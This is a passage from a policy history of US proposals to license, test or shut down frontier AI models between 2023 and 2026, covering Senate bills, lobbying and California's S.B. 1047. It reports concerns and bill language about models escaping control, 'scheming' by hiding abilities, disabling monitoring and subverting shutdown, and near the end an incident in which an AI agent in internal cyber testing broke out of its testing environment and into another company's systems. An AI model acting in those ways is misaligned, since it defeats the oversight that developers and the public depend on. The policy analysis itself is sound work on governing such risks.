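If MIRI was right, the license check also came too late. A check before release can work against terrorists, who usually need access to a model before they can misuse it, but a model that acts against its developer's wishes can do so during training or while employees are using it inside the company. MIRI therefore wanted tests during development as well as before release, and security standards designed to prevent a model from escaping as well as being stolen. It noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily committed to test for such risks.

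MIRI admitted that these tests would be hard. Experts can test for misuse by listing the most dangerous things someone might do with a model and checking whether the model helps. Testing for autonomy requires them to discover everything the model can do, and nobody had a scientific way of knowing when they had found it all. MIRI thought this called for more research and that the risk should still be included.

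That difficulty is also the best argument for the senators' shorter list. An official who blocks a model worth billions of dollars needs evidence that will survive an appeal. For weapons, the bill's baseline let the office compare what a person could do with the model and without it. There was no obvious equivalent for a model that might one day disobey its developer. The bill would also have drawn on government agencies whose staff understood pathogens, nuclear material and hacking. A fixed list would have protected companies from political interference too. Conservatives had feared that the Bennet–Welch commission would police opinions, but an office that could test only for weapons and cyber risks would have had little basis for blocking a chatbot over its politics.

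The argument from measurement has weakened, because testing for weapons has not proved simple either. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* listed loss of control among the risks that lacked agreed evaluation methods, along with cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. If Congress could ask an office to develop tests for cyber and weapons risks, it could also have asked for research on autonomy, perhaps with a duty to report results but no power to block a model because of them.

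Like the Romney group's plan, California's S.B. 1047 focused on catastrophes, but it also covered loss of control. According to CSET, its critical harms included crimes by a model acting without human oversight that caused mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely.

Some of MIRI's concerns overlapped with the bill's cyber tests, since a model that can break into a protected network for a criminal might also do so on its own. When the bill appeared, MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation described it in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* as protection against both "misuse and misalignment," the second meaning a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The bill's text does not support this description, because it never mentions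 misalignment and its definition of "deploy" covered only releases outside the company. A developer could have used a dangerous model internally for years without submitting it for review, although the developer would have had to follow the red-teaming and cybersecurity standards.

The sponsors did leave a way to widen the mandate. The under secretary would study unforeseen risks and report to Congress within three years and then at least every two years. If the bill had become law in December 2024, the first study would have been due by December 2027. Before that date, in September 2026, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Senate leaders about models escaping human oversight and committing cybercrimes. It asked for independent evaluation before companies deployed models, whether internally or externally, as MIRI had recommended two years earlier.

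The risks on the Romney group's 2024 list are still a concern in the Senate. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, said he was working on legislation about biological or nuclear threats. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted AI tested for whether it could help with sophisticated cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons.

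### The end of the bill

MIRI had also asked in May 2024 for outside audits, arguing that laboratories should not evaluate themselves. Under the bill, the developer would test its model and the office would evaluate the results. This was better than self-certification, but the office would have depended on the developer to try hard to find its own model's dangerous abilities. MIRI had also warned that anyone with a model's weights could quickly and cheaply undo the training that taught it to refuse dangerous requests. The bill directed the office to judge whether a model had sufficient safeguards, but it did not say whether such training should count as a safeguard if the developer planned to publish the weights.

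The senators introduced the bill on December 19, 2024, fifteen days before the Congress ended, which left no time to revise these points. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "bipartisan launchpad for action next Congress." Romney hoped it would start a discussion in Congress and the incoming Trump administration, but he had not run for reelection and left the Senate on January 3, 2025, the day the bill expired.

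Reed, Moran, King and Hassan all remained in the Senate and could have reintroduced the bill, but none appears to have done so by December 2026. The American Institute of Physics' legislative tracker page, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, lists only one action on the bill, its introduction.

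## Why none of the proposals was enacted

None of the plans for a federal body to license or review AI reached a markup, the meeting at which a Senate committee amends a bill and votes on whether to send it to the full Senate. The Blumenthal–Hawley plan never had a legal text, and the Romney group's plan got one only in the last weeks of the Congress. The table also includes three narrower or lighter AI bills that got further.

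| Proposal | Legal text | Committee | Furthest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bennet–Welch commission (S. 1671) | Yes | Commerce | Referral, May 2023 |
| Warren–Graham commission (S. 2597) | Yes | Judiciary | Referral, July 2023 |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | No | None | Subcommittee hearings, 2023 and 2024 |
| Romney group's framework | No | None | Letter to Schumer's working group, April 2024 |
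| Romney group's bill (S. 5616) | Yes | Commerce | Referral, December 2024 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill on Section 230 and AI (S. 1993) | Yes | Commerce | Blocked on the Senate floor, December 2023 |
| Thune–Klobuchar self-certification bill (S. 3312) | Yes | Commerce | Committee approval, July 2024 |
| Bill to make the AI Safety Institute permanent (S. 4178) | Yes | Commerce | Committee approval, July 2024 |

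AI bills normally failed in that Congress. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, counted more than 150 of them and found that none became law, according to a copy of its tracker on Longterm Wiki. The count leaves out AI provisions in larger laws, such as those in the annual defense acts, which dealt mostly with the military's own use of AI. State legislatures passed far more AI laws, including 131 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). The report's summary also gives a figure of 49, which could cover either 2023 alone or all the years up to 2023.

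Part of the explanation has to apply to AI bills in general, and the rest has to account for why the Commerce Committee approved two lighter bills but never took up the Bennet–Welch commission proposal.

### Commerce and Judiciary

The Federal Bar Association's *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence* counts more than two dozen congressional committees with jurisdiction over AI issues. In the Senate, jurisdiction was split awkwardly between Judiciary, which held the best-known hearings, and Commerce, which received most of the bills. Hawley and Blumenthal led the Judiciary subcommittee that had questioned Altman, but when they introduced their Section 230 bill in June 2023, the Senate sent it to Commerce (ProPublica, *S.1993*, 2023). Commerce has jurisdiction over communications law, which includes Section 230, so the two senators could not mark up their own bill.

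The committee split explains less about the fate of the licensing plans themselves. The Warren–Graham bill went to Judiciary, where Graham was the senior Republican and the chairman, Durbin, had said in May that he hoped Congress would create an American agency for AI. The committee still did not act on it. The commission bill by Bennet and Welch went to Commerce, where Welch was a member, but that did not help it pass. Blumenthal and Hawley might have had trouble with Commerce, but they never finished a licensing bill.

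### The objection of December 13, 2023

Hawley tried to bypass the Commerce Committee by asking the full Senate to pass the Section 230 bill by unanimous consent. The bill was much narrower than his framework with Blumenthal. It would only have removed Section 230 as a defense in cases about generative AI, without creating an agency or a license.

Two days earlier, the R Street Institute (2023) and other groups had written to Schumer and McConnell that the bill threatened free expression and innovation. Akin's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023) names some of the others, which rarely agree on much: the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, and Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group.

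On the Senate floor, Hawley described a Bing chatbot that had urged a journalist to leave his wife, and a man who killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him. He wanted parents to be able to sue AI companies as they can sue drug companies. Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, stopped the bill by objecting. He was the only senator to object, according to Communications Daily's *Davidson Wants NTIA to Focus on Pragmatic, Law-Based AI Solutions* (2023).

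Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill*, which is hostile to both Cruz and Hawley, reproduces most of their exchange. Cruz complained that the Commerce Committee had not debated the bill, heard testimony on it or marked it up. He also opposed its substance, saying that investors had put more than $38 billion into American AI start-ups that year, over 14 times the Chinese figure, and that the country had to keep its lead. Hawley reminded him that he had once favored letting people take technology companies to court. Cruz answered that he still did for social media, if Congress targeted the liability carefully, but that he did not want trial lawyers to "sue the living daylights out of every technology company" over AI.

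Cruz's procedural complaint also protected his own committee, so it is unclear how much of his objection was about jurisdiction and how much was about AI. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Bill Threatens National Security*, an article from the conservative group Digital Liberty, had predicted that the sponsors' colleagues on the Commerce Committee would block the bill. Cruz offered to work with Hawley on a different version. But he also warned the Senate against colleagues, many of them Democrats, who wanted government to play "a very heavy hand" in regulating AI, and a licensing agency would have meant more regulation than the bill he had just stopped.

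A single senator's objection can block passage by unanimous consent, but Schumer could still have scheduled debate and a cloture vote on any of these bills. In April 2024, on the day the Romney group published its framework, Hawley criticized Senate leaders for not bringing AI legislation to the floor, according to his office's *Hawley Urges Senate Leadership to Protect Americans and U.S. Elections* (2024). Cloture would have required 60 votes, however, and nothing suggests that a licensing bill had them.

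Eleven senators put their names to the four plans for a new body, each to only one. Only four were Republicans (Graham, Hawley, Romney and Moran). Even if all four had agreed on a single bill and every Democrat and independent had joined them, it would have had 55 votes, five short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster.

The most widely sponsored of the licensing and review plans, the Romney group's bill, had five sponsors. By comparison, the last successful change to Section 230, a law against websites that profit from sex trafficking, had 70 Senate cosponsors, according to Cruz, and drew only two votes against it.

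### What the lobbying figures show

Lobbying on AI grew quickly after ChatGPT appeared. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, counted 158 organizations that mentioned AI in their federal lobbying disclosures in 2022 and 451 in 2023 (TIME, 2024). Tech Edition's *AI companies increased federal lobbying in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025) gave a slightly revised count of 458 for 2023 and a count of 648 for 2024, a rise of about 41 percent.

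Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that had endorsed the Warren–Graham bill, used a broader definition and found 566 clients lobbying on AI in 2023, up from 272 the year before, The Hill reported. Those clients employed 2,136 lobbyists on the issue, according to Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*.

Public Citizen's *Corporate Lobbyists From Every Industry Swarm Washington to Influence AI Regulations* found that 80 percent of these lobbyists came from industries other than AI development, such as finance, health care, transportation and defense. Many businesses in those industries already answered to a regulator they knew, which would have given them a reason to prefer IBM's plan to leave AI regulation to existing agencies.

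The spending figures are harder to use because they aren't limited to AI. Technology companies spent $85.6 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $68 million in 2023, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). That total also covers issues such as children's safety, patents and broadband, and it includes the $10.2 million that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, spent while fighting a law to force the app's sale. OpenAI's spending rose from $260,000 to $1.7 million, and that of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz from $950,000 to $1.7 million, both far less than Meta's $24.2 million. Nobody knows what share of the total went to AI, though by 2025 lobbying firms were earning almost $130 million a year from AI work, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

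Disclosure forms are also a poor guide to what a company wanted. DeepLearning.AI's *AI Lobby Expands* explains that OpenSecrets searches the forms for "AI" and "artificial intelligence." That search would count a group that lobbied for a license the same as one that lobbied against it.

Reporters supplied some of what the forms leave out. TIME found that many companies sounded cooperative in public but tended to ask for permissive or voluntary rules in closed-door meetings. Tech Edition reported that in 2024 Microsoft backed a bill to give researchers access to public computing resources, and OpenAI backed the House bill to put the AI Safety Institute into law. Both companies had called for licensing in 2023. An institute with no power to refuse approval was a much smaller request, although a company may reasonably back a bill that has a chance of passing.

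In September 2024 the Associated Press reported that lawmakers and lobbyists thought the industry's campaign had worked, and pointed to the lack of movement on any bill to regulate AI (ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*). Lobbyists have an interest in saying so, since clients pay them for results. The two bills that Microsoft and OpenAI supported also failed, which makes it harder to credit the companies with stopping the others.

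### The executive order and the election

There is little sign that senators interested in a law saw less need for one after President Biden announced voluntary commitments in July 2023 and issued his executive order in October. The Congressional Research Service noted that some opponents of regulation argued that the industry was taking steps to regulate itself, but those senators do not appear to have agreed.

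On January 11, 2024, ten weeks after the order, Schumer told the Senate that legislating on AI would be one of its top priorities for the year, according to the Congressional Record. The Romney group published its plan in April and used the order's compute threshold. The Commerce Committee approved its two bills that July.

The order may have mattered less directly, by giving companies somewhere else to lobby. Public Citizen found that the number of lobbyists hired to approach the White House on AI rose from 323 in the first quarter of 2023 to 921 by the end of the year.

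The 2024 election came too late to explain most of the inaction on the proposals. In July the Republican Party adopted a platform that promised to repeal Biden's order and support "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing." A party that rejected the order's reporting rules was unlikely to accept a licensing requirement. By then, however, the Bennet–Welch bill had been in committee for 14 months and the Warren–Graham bill for almost a year. The Associated Press reported in September that few people expected any AI bill to pass before the election.

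The election hurt the Romney group's bill, which the sponsors introduced six weeks after Republicans had won the White House and both chambers of Congress. Axios described the new majority as focused on deregulation and innovation. A licensing bill would also have had to pass the House, where leaders had taken a different approach. Their 24-member task force on AI issued 89 recommendations in December 2024, and one of its guiding principles was to keep regulating AI sector by sector.

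### What the agency was for

Supporters of a new body disagreed about which danger it should address. IDDP's *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI*, an August 2023 review of the bills, described a growing divide between "near-term risks," such as discrimination, loss of privacy and manipulation, and "existential risks," such as a system that escapes human control. It called that Congress's bills a "scattered approach" to both.

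Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who works on technology policy at Stanford, worried that warnings from Altman and others were focusing regulation on distant risks, and that lawmakers thinking about the end of humanity would overlook less dramatic harms. A person familiar with AI companies' dealings with Congress described the industry's "fetish for regulation" as a thinly veiled attempt to escape responsibility for the social consequences of its work (Los Angeles Times' *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help* (2023)).

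The four plans addressed different problems. The two commission bills were aimed at large platforms, the Blumenthal–Hawley framework mostly at harms such as deepfakes, and the Romney plan at weapons and cyberattacks. One bill could in principle have covered all of these, but each required different staff, tests and thresholds. A senator worried mainly about teenagers on Instagram had no particular reason to spend a year negotiating over a computing threshold of 10^26 operations.

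The disagreement over what kind of agency to create also made the idea easy to support in general. In May 2023 a senator could call for "an agency" and mean a platform commission, a product-safety office or a nuclear-style licensing board. But committees can only mark up a specific text, and by the time specific texts existed, each had few supporters.

### What voters thought of it

Public opposition was not the obstacle. In a February 2024 survey of 3,610 registered voters by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, 74 percent favored a new federal agency for AI, including 68 percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats (Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus, *Artificial Intelligence: A National Survey of Registered Voters*, 2024). Support was 71 percent in very Republican congressional districts and 75 percent in very Democratic ones.

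But the survey described an agency that would monitor AI, try to anticipate problems, define best practices, recommend regulations, and enforce those the government had adopted. It did not mention the power to keep a product off the market, so it did not describe a licensing agency.

A separate question described a proposal closer to licensing. AI programs would have to pass a test, run by the government or by an outside body it had verified, before going into general use. The researchers compared this to the testing of new drugs. Eighty-one percent of respondents were in favor, as were 76 percent of Republicans. But the proposal covered only programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or insurance coverage for a medical treatment. These are the uses IBM wanted to regulate. The proposal would not have required a test for a frontier model with no particular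 purpose.

When asked about the most powerful AI systems, 77 percent of respondents wanted the United States to work toward an international treaty and an international agency that could inspect large-scale AI projects. They were not asked whether an American agency should be able to block a model like GPT-4.

The method probably affected the answers, though it is hard to say in which direction. Before giving a view, respondents read a briefing and then arguments for and against each proposal, and experts on both sides had checked the text. Majorities found four of the five arguments against testing convincing but still supported it. This preparation makes the answers more considered than those in an ordinary poll, but less like what senators hear from constituents who have read no briefing. The respondents also came from online panels that people choose to join, so the published margin of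 error, under two points, understates the uncertainty.

Later surveys had similar results. In a 2025 survey of 1,202 adults, the Program for Public Consultation again found bipartisan majorities for regulating AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 65 percent of respondents, including majorities in both parties, thought the government had done too little.

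None of these figures measures how much voters cared. A senator who ignores a proposal that 74 percent support loses few votes if almost nobody votes on the issue. The companies and trade groups affected by a license would have cared a great deal, and in 2023 they had more than 2,000 lobbyists working on AI.

### Privacy law and California's S.B. 1047

Congress was trying to pass a general privacy law long before it took up frontier AI, and it still has not passed one. In July 2022 a House committee approved a bill by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. In April 2024 Cantwell and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the two committees with jurisdiction, agreed on a new draft. That June the House committee canceled its markup shortly before it was due to begin, after Republican leaders objected. Members had argued for years over whether a federal law should override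 state laws and whether people should be able to sue over violations.

A former congressional worker recalled in Tech Policy Press that advocates had put much effort into privacy and competition bills but made little progress in the 118th Congress (*Welcome to Session 2 of the 118th US Congress*). The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act, but the bill died because the House never voted on it. Another of Hawley's bills, which would have let victims of child sexual abuse material sue technology companies, had overwhelming committee support but sat for months until a Democrat blocked it on the floor (The Hill, *Democrat blocks request to strip tech companies of legal immunity*).

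These bills failed despite having most of what the licensing plans lacked, including finished text, committee approval, powerful sponsors and, in one case, 91 votes in the Senate. The licensing plans would therefore probably have failed even if their sponsors had settled every argument about thresholds and tests.

California offers a different comparison because its legislature has no filibuster and Democrats held the governorship and large majorities in both houses. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced S.B. 1047 in February 2024. His first version would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state government to receive safety certifications from developers of the largest models and issue guidance. The division would have had no power to license or refuse models.

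Anthropic asked California legislators to drop the proposed Frontier Model Division from SB 1047, and in August 2024 an Assembly committee did so, along with making other changes the industry wanted. A smaller board inside an existing state agency would have taken over some of the division's work. OpenAI, whose chief executive had asked the Senate for a licensing agency 15 months earlier, opposed the bill even after the changes and argued that rules on frontier safety should come from the federal government. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller specialized models could be just as dangerous.

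That same month he signed laws requiring companies to label AI-generated content and disclose information about their training data. Colorado had enacted a law on consumer protection and disclosure in AI in May. State governments were willing to regulate AI in 2024, but the first provision California's legislators dropped was the one creating a regulator.

### Weighing the causes

The Senate proposals failed mainly for lack of votes. Every plan faced this shortage before the election, and it would have stopped a license even if the sponsors had agreed with one another. California's example suggests that a license would have had trouble even without the filibuster, since the state's Democratic legislature and governor did not enact a weaker measure.

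Divided committee jurisdiction and the executive order explain much less. Jurisdiction held up Hawley's Section 230 bill, but the Judiciary Committee also took no action on a commission bill that was its own to consider. The executive order did not satisfy the Romney group, which wrote its plan afterward. The election ended the last bill's chances in the next Congress but had little effect on the others.

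The effect of lobbying is harder to determine. Cruz and the industry made the same arguments about China and the cost of lawsuits, but a conservative senator from Texas might well have made them without being lobbied. The number of lobbying clients and the amount they spent don't show what any senator would have done otherwise. The clearest case of company influence on a frontier AI bill is in California, where Anthropic asked in writing for a specific change and got it.

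The supporters' disagreements and the lack of a push by the leadership are equally hard to separate. Schumer may have left licensing out of his roadmap because its supporters wanted four different things, but they may also have failed to agree because he never offered them floor time, which usually makes senators compromise.

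## From licenses to testing and blocking powers, 2025–2026

On May 8, 2025, two years after asking the Senate for a licensing agency, Altman testified there again. He appeared before the Commerce Committee, chaired by Cruz, at a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race." Fortune (2025) described Altman's testimony as "worlds away" from his first appearance.

### The companies change their positions

Cruz asked how harmful it would be for the United States to follow the European Union and create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI, according to Tech Policy Press' transcript. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman answered. Brad Smith of Microsoft agreed that the country had to be "very careful not to have these pre-approval requirements," because they would slow innovation. In 2023, Fortune reported that Smith wanted new rules for the most powerful models, "best implemented by a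 new government agency." That year he also called a license indispensable in some high-risk situations.

Cruz phrased the question to invite that answer. The EU's AI Act does not require companies to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model. Cruz also described California's S.B. 1047 as "a California DMV for AI model registration," although the bill gave no agency the power to refuse a model. In 2023, both men had supported a license for a handful of frontier models. That would have been much narrower than the system Cruz described, but neither pointed this out.

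When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, but added that he had become more afraid of rules going too far "as I've learned more about how the world works." He compared AI to air travel, where passengers trust a plane without testing it themselves. They can do this largely because the Federal Aviation Administration has certified the plane, which was Smith's argument for a license in 2023. Altman was the only one of the four witnesses who did not think the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set AI standards, though he said it could help.

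Politics probably contributed to the change, since Republicans now controlled the White House and Congress. OpenAI's interests had changed too. In 2023 Altman had wanted a license for future models, so it would have had little effect on the company at first. By 2025 more than 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, and a license could have delayed the products OpenAI was about to sell them.

A year later OpenAI partly returned to its earlier position. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a June 2 blueprint for a federal law, asked Congress to require a government evaluation of the most capable models before public release. The requirement would begin only once the evaluator, CAISI (the renamed AI Safety Institute), had enough expertise and capacity. CAISI would examine a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but its role was "not to approve or block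 deployments." The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would then have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI also proposed annual outside audits, reports of serious safety incidents, whistleblower protections and a ban on federal agencies using unevaluated frontier systems. It listed the risks as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. The proposal called for review before deployment but no license, although Altman had told Graham in 2023 that an agency should be able to take a company's license away.

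In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) concluded that "mandatory" in the blueprint "quietly becomes closer to 'advisory.'" She compared an evaluator that cannot withhold permission to a government red team with a disclosure requirement. She thought this was workable for most risks but was the plan's weakest point for a catastrophe such as a pandemic, which neither publicity nor a later lawsuit can undo.

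Khan was most critical of the deadline rule, under which the evaluation would matter least when CAISI was busiest. A House draft from the same week implied funding of about $100 million a year, and CAISI would have to compete with the companies for staff. She suggested a limited extension instead of automatic permission, which seems a fair compromise because an evaluator with no deadline could block a model by never finishing. The Romney group's bill of December 2024 would also have let a model go on sale after 90 days if officials did nothing, but it would have allowed them to prohibit the release before then.

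She also doubted that the tests could work yet. There was no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop the methods with the companies it would be measuring. Because whoever designs a benchmark decides what counts as dangerous, a neutral law could end up enforcing the industry's own standards. OpenAI assumed that certified private firms would do regular assessments and audits. Khan pointed out that with only about five frontier laboratories, government staff could assess them directly, which might be faster and more independent.

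Anthropic (2026) published its framework eight days after OpenAI's and went further. It wanted governments to eventually be able to stop or discourage the release of a model with a serious chance of causing a catastrophe. One of several designs it offered lawmakers was an agency that could fine a developer, stop it from deploying further models until it corrected a violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Anthropic said policymakers could begin with something lighter.

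Anthropic's proposal would also limit the agency, which could be required to go to court for each remedy. It could act only on listed violations, such as a missing risk report or an outside evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe, and not on its own judgment that a model was dangerous. Much would therefore depend on the outside evaluators. Anthropic suggested that the government might license *them*, and perhaps assign them to companies at random so that developers could not choose a lenient one.

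The framework covered developers that trained models with more than 10^25 operations and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on research. The compute threshold was a tenth of the one in Biden's order and the Romney bill, but the revenue and spending test would exempt small firms. In 2024 Anthropic had asked California's legislators to drop a proposed state regulator for frontier models, so its position had also moved, but toward government oversight.

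### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal had already proposed compulsory testing in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), S. 2938, which they introduced on September 29, 2025, and which went to the Commerce Committee. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a program for testing advanced AI systems, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, so the threshold could again fall behind the technology.

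Every developer of such a system would have to take part in the program and hand over whatever the department requested, which could include the system's code, training data and weights. Nobody could release a covered system, or publish it for others to download, without complying. The fine for violations would be at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum. The Romney group's bill had capped fines for comparable violations at $1 million a day.

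The release ban resembles a license, but it only requires a company to participate and supply information, not to have its model pass a test. If the department's testers found that a model could deceive its operators and disable its own monitoring, they would give the company a formal report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them. The company, having participated, could then legally release the model.

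Officials could have more power than this, because Hawley and Blumenthal did not define "participate" or set a deadline for the tests. An energy secretary could argue that a company had not finished participating until the department had finished testing, and so hold a model back indefinitely. The company would probably sue, and the bill provides no appeal process of its own. A short clause on timing would remove the ambiguity.

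The harms on the bill's list are much closer to Altman's concerns of 2023 than the senators' earlier framework was. The program would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents," including:

- loss of control
- weaponization by a foreign adversary or terrorist group
- threats to critical infrastructure
- "scheming," in which a system deceives its operators, for example by hiding its real abilities
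- significant damage to civil liberties, economic competition or the labor market

The definition of loss of control is broad. It covers a system that subverts its shutdown mechanism, but also one that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or behaves contrary to its instructions. A customer-service chatbot that wrote a poem on request could meet this definition. This breadth does little harm while the consequence is an entry in a government database, but it would matter a great deal if Congress later used the same words as grounds for refusing a license.

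The sponsors left room for a license. Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, based on the test results, and update it every year. In the plan, the secretary would recommend standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements," and state whether oversight needed a new office or agency. The program would also develop options, including nationalization, in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The bill defines this as AI that can work independently for long periods, match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

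In 2023 the senators proposed the license first and left the tests undefined. Critics such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology told them that the government needed to define safety before it could license anyone. S. 2938 puts testing first, using several years of tests to work out what a license should require. This answers the criticism, but a dangerous model could go on sale while the government is still learning from it.

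The senators also dropped the parts of their earlier framework that covered facial recognition, allowed private lawsuits, required watermarks on deepfakes, protected children and gave enforcement to an independent body. S. 2938 is narrower and easier to administer. The Energy Department already has the classified computers, security clearances and weapons specialists that Khan thought CAISI would struggle to obtain, and the Romney group had considered placing their licensing system there. The department also had some experience with frontier models. Altman told the Commerce Committee in May 2025 that the national laboratories, which the department oversees, were the only outside organization to which OpenAI had given a copy of its weights.

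MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation supported the bill. The group's president, Brad Carson, welcomed it after a year in which Congress had mostly debated whether to do away with AI rules. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), by a specialist blogger, noted that the bill gave the department no formal power to regulate developers. The blogger nevertheless called it a "de facto regulatory scheme," since companies would have to supply information under threat of a fine, and thought it certain to grow into active regulation. That prediction is too confident, because Congress would have to pass another law. The blogger's stronger objection is that the bill provides no new money. Blumenthal himself had warned in 2023 against agencies without funds and scientists.

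### A model blocked without a licensing law

In June 2026 the Trump administration showed that it could stop a model without any of these bills. On June 2 the White House published an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, but within two weeks the Commerce Department had placed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) called the step unprecedented.

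The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find security flaws and show how to exploit them. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only days earlier. The controls applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic said it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Later that month the department lifted the controls and Anthropic restored the models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

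This was in effect a recall, the power that Marcus had wanted for an AI agency in 2023. The government used it much faster than a 90-day review would have allowed. But Congress had not written export controls to decide whether a chatbot is safe, and Anthropic had no published safety test to pass beforehand. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) found it hard to see a coherent strategy. It described an administration that had removed oversight in January 2025 and was now "fumbling toward" ever more drastic control of the industry, and of Anthropic in particular.

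The episode may have made a statute more attractive to the companies. They had assumed that without one, nobody could hold back a release. After June they faced a government that could do so suddenly and on grounds of its own choosing. A law would at least bring deadlines, written standards and a right of appeal.

### Rules for the largest developers, and a shutdown order

In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, worked on transparency and audits. On June 4, 2026, they and four colleagues released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. Roll Call reported that the draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and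 material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

On July 23 they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements as documentation for each model, risk-management plans, independent audits and reports of safety incidents, with heavier duties for larger developers. The bill would set the first federal safety rules for the most powerful systems, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The sponsors' summaries mention no license and no power to stop a release. Companies would have to disclose their risks to the government and the public, much as Biden's order had made companies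 report to the Commerce Department, but they would also have to undergo outside audits.

On the same day, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to address models that are already causing harm. Companies would have to build a "kill switch" into the most powerful models. In certain emergencies, including a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut a model down or limit it. A company without the switch could owe up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored a shutdown order up to $20 million a day. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

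A shutdown order avoids the hardest problem with licensing, which is predicting incidents, because officials would act after one had occurred. It could also cover a model whose danger testing had missed, which the Romney bill did not clearly allow. It would not affect copies that other people had already downloaded, and some harms happen too quickly for an order to help.

Lieu and Moran's bill came days after an incident of the kind they had in mind. In July the AI company Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent combined OpenAI's GPT with a model OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI said the break-in happened during an internal test of how well its models could carry out complex cyberattacks, and that the model had broken out of its testing environment.

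A license to deploy would not have prevented this, because OpenAI had not asked to deploy anything. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had made this argument to the Romney group in 2024. S. 2938 addresses the problem better than the Romney bill did. Its release ban applies only when a system leaves its developer's custody, but developers must take part in testing as soon as they take steps toward a covered training run. The Energy Department could therefore demand an unreleased model and examine it. It is unclear whether officials would have found the flaw in OpenAI's testing environment, since they would have been testing the model and not the company's security.

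### The Senate leaders' draft

In September 2026, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on the bill, based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Companies could challenge a decision to block a model in federal court. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill would also override state AI laws.

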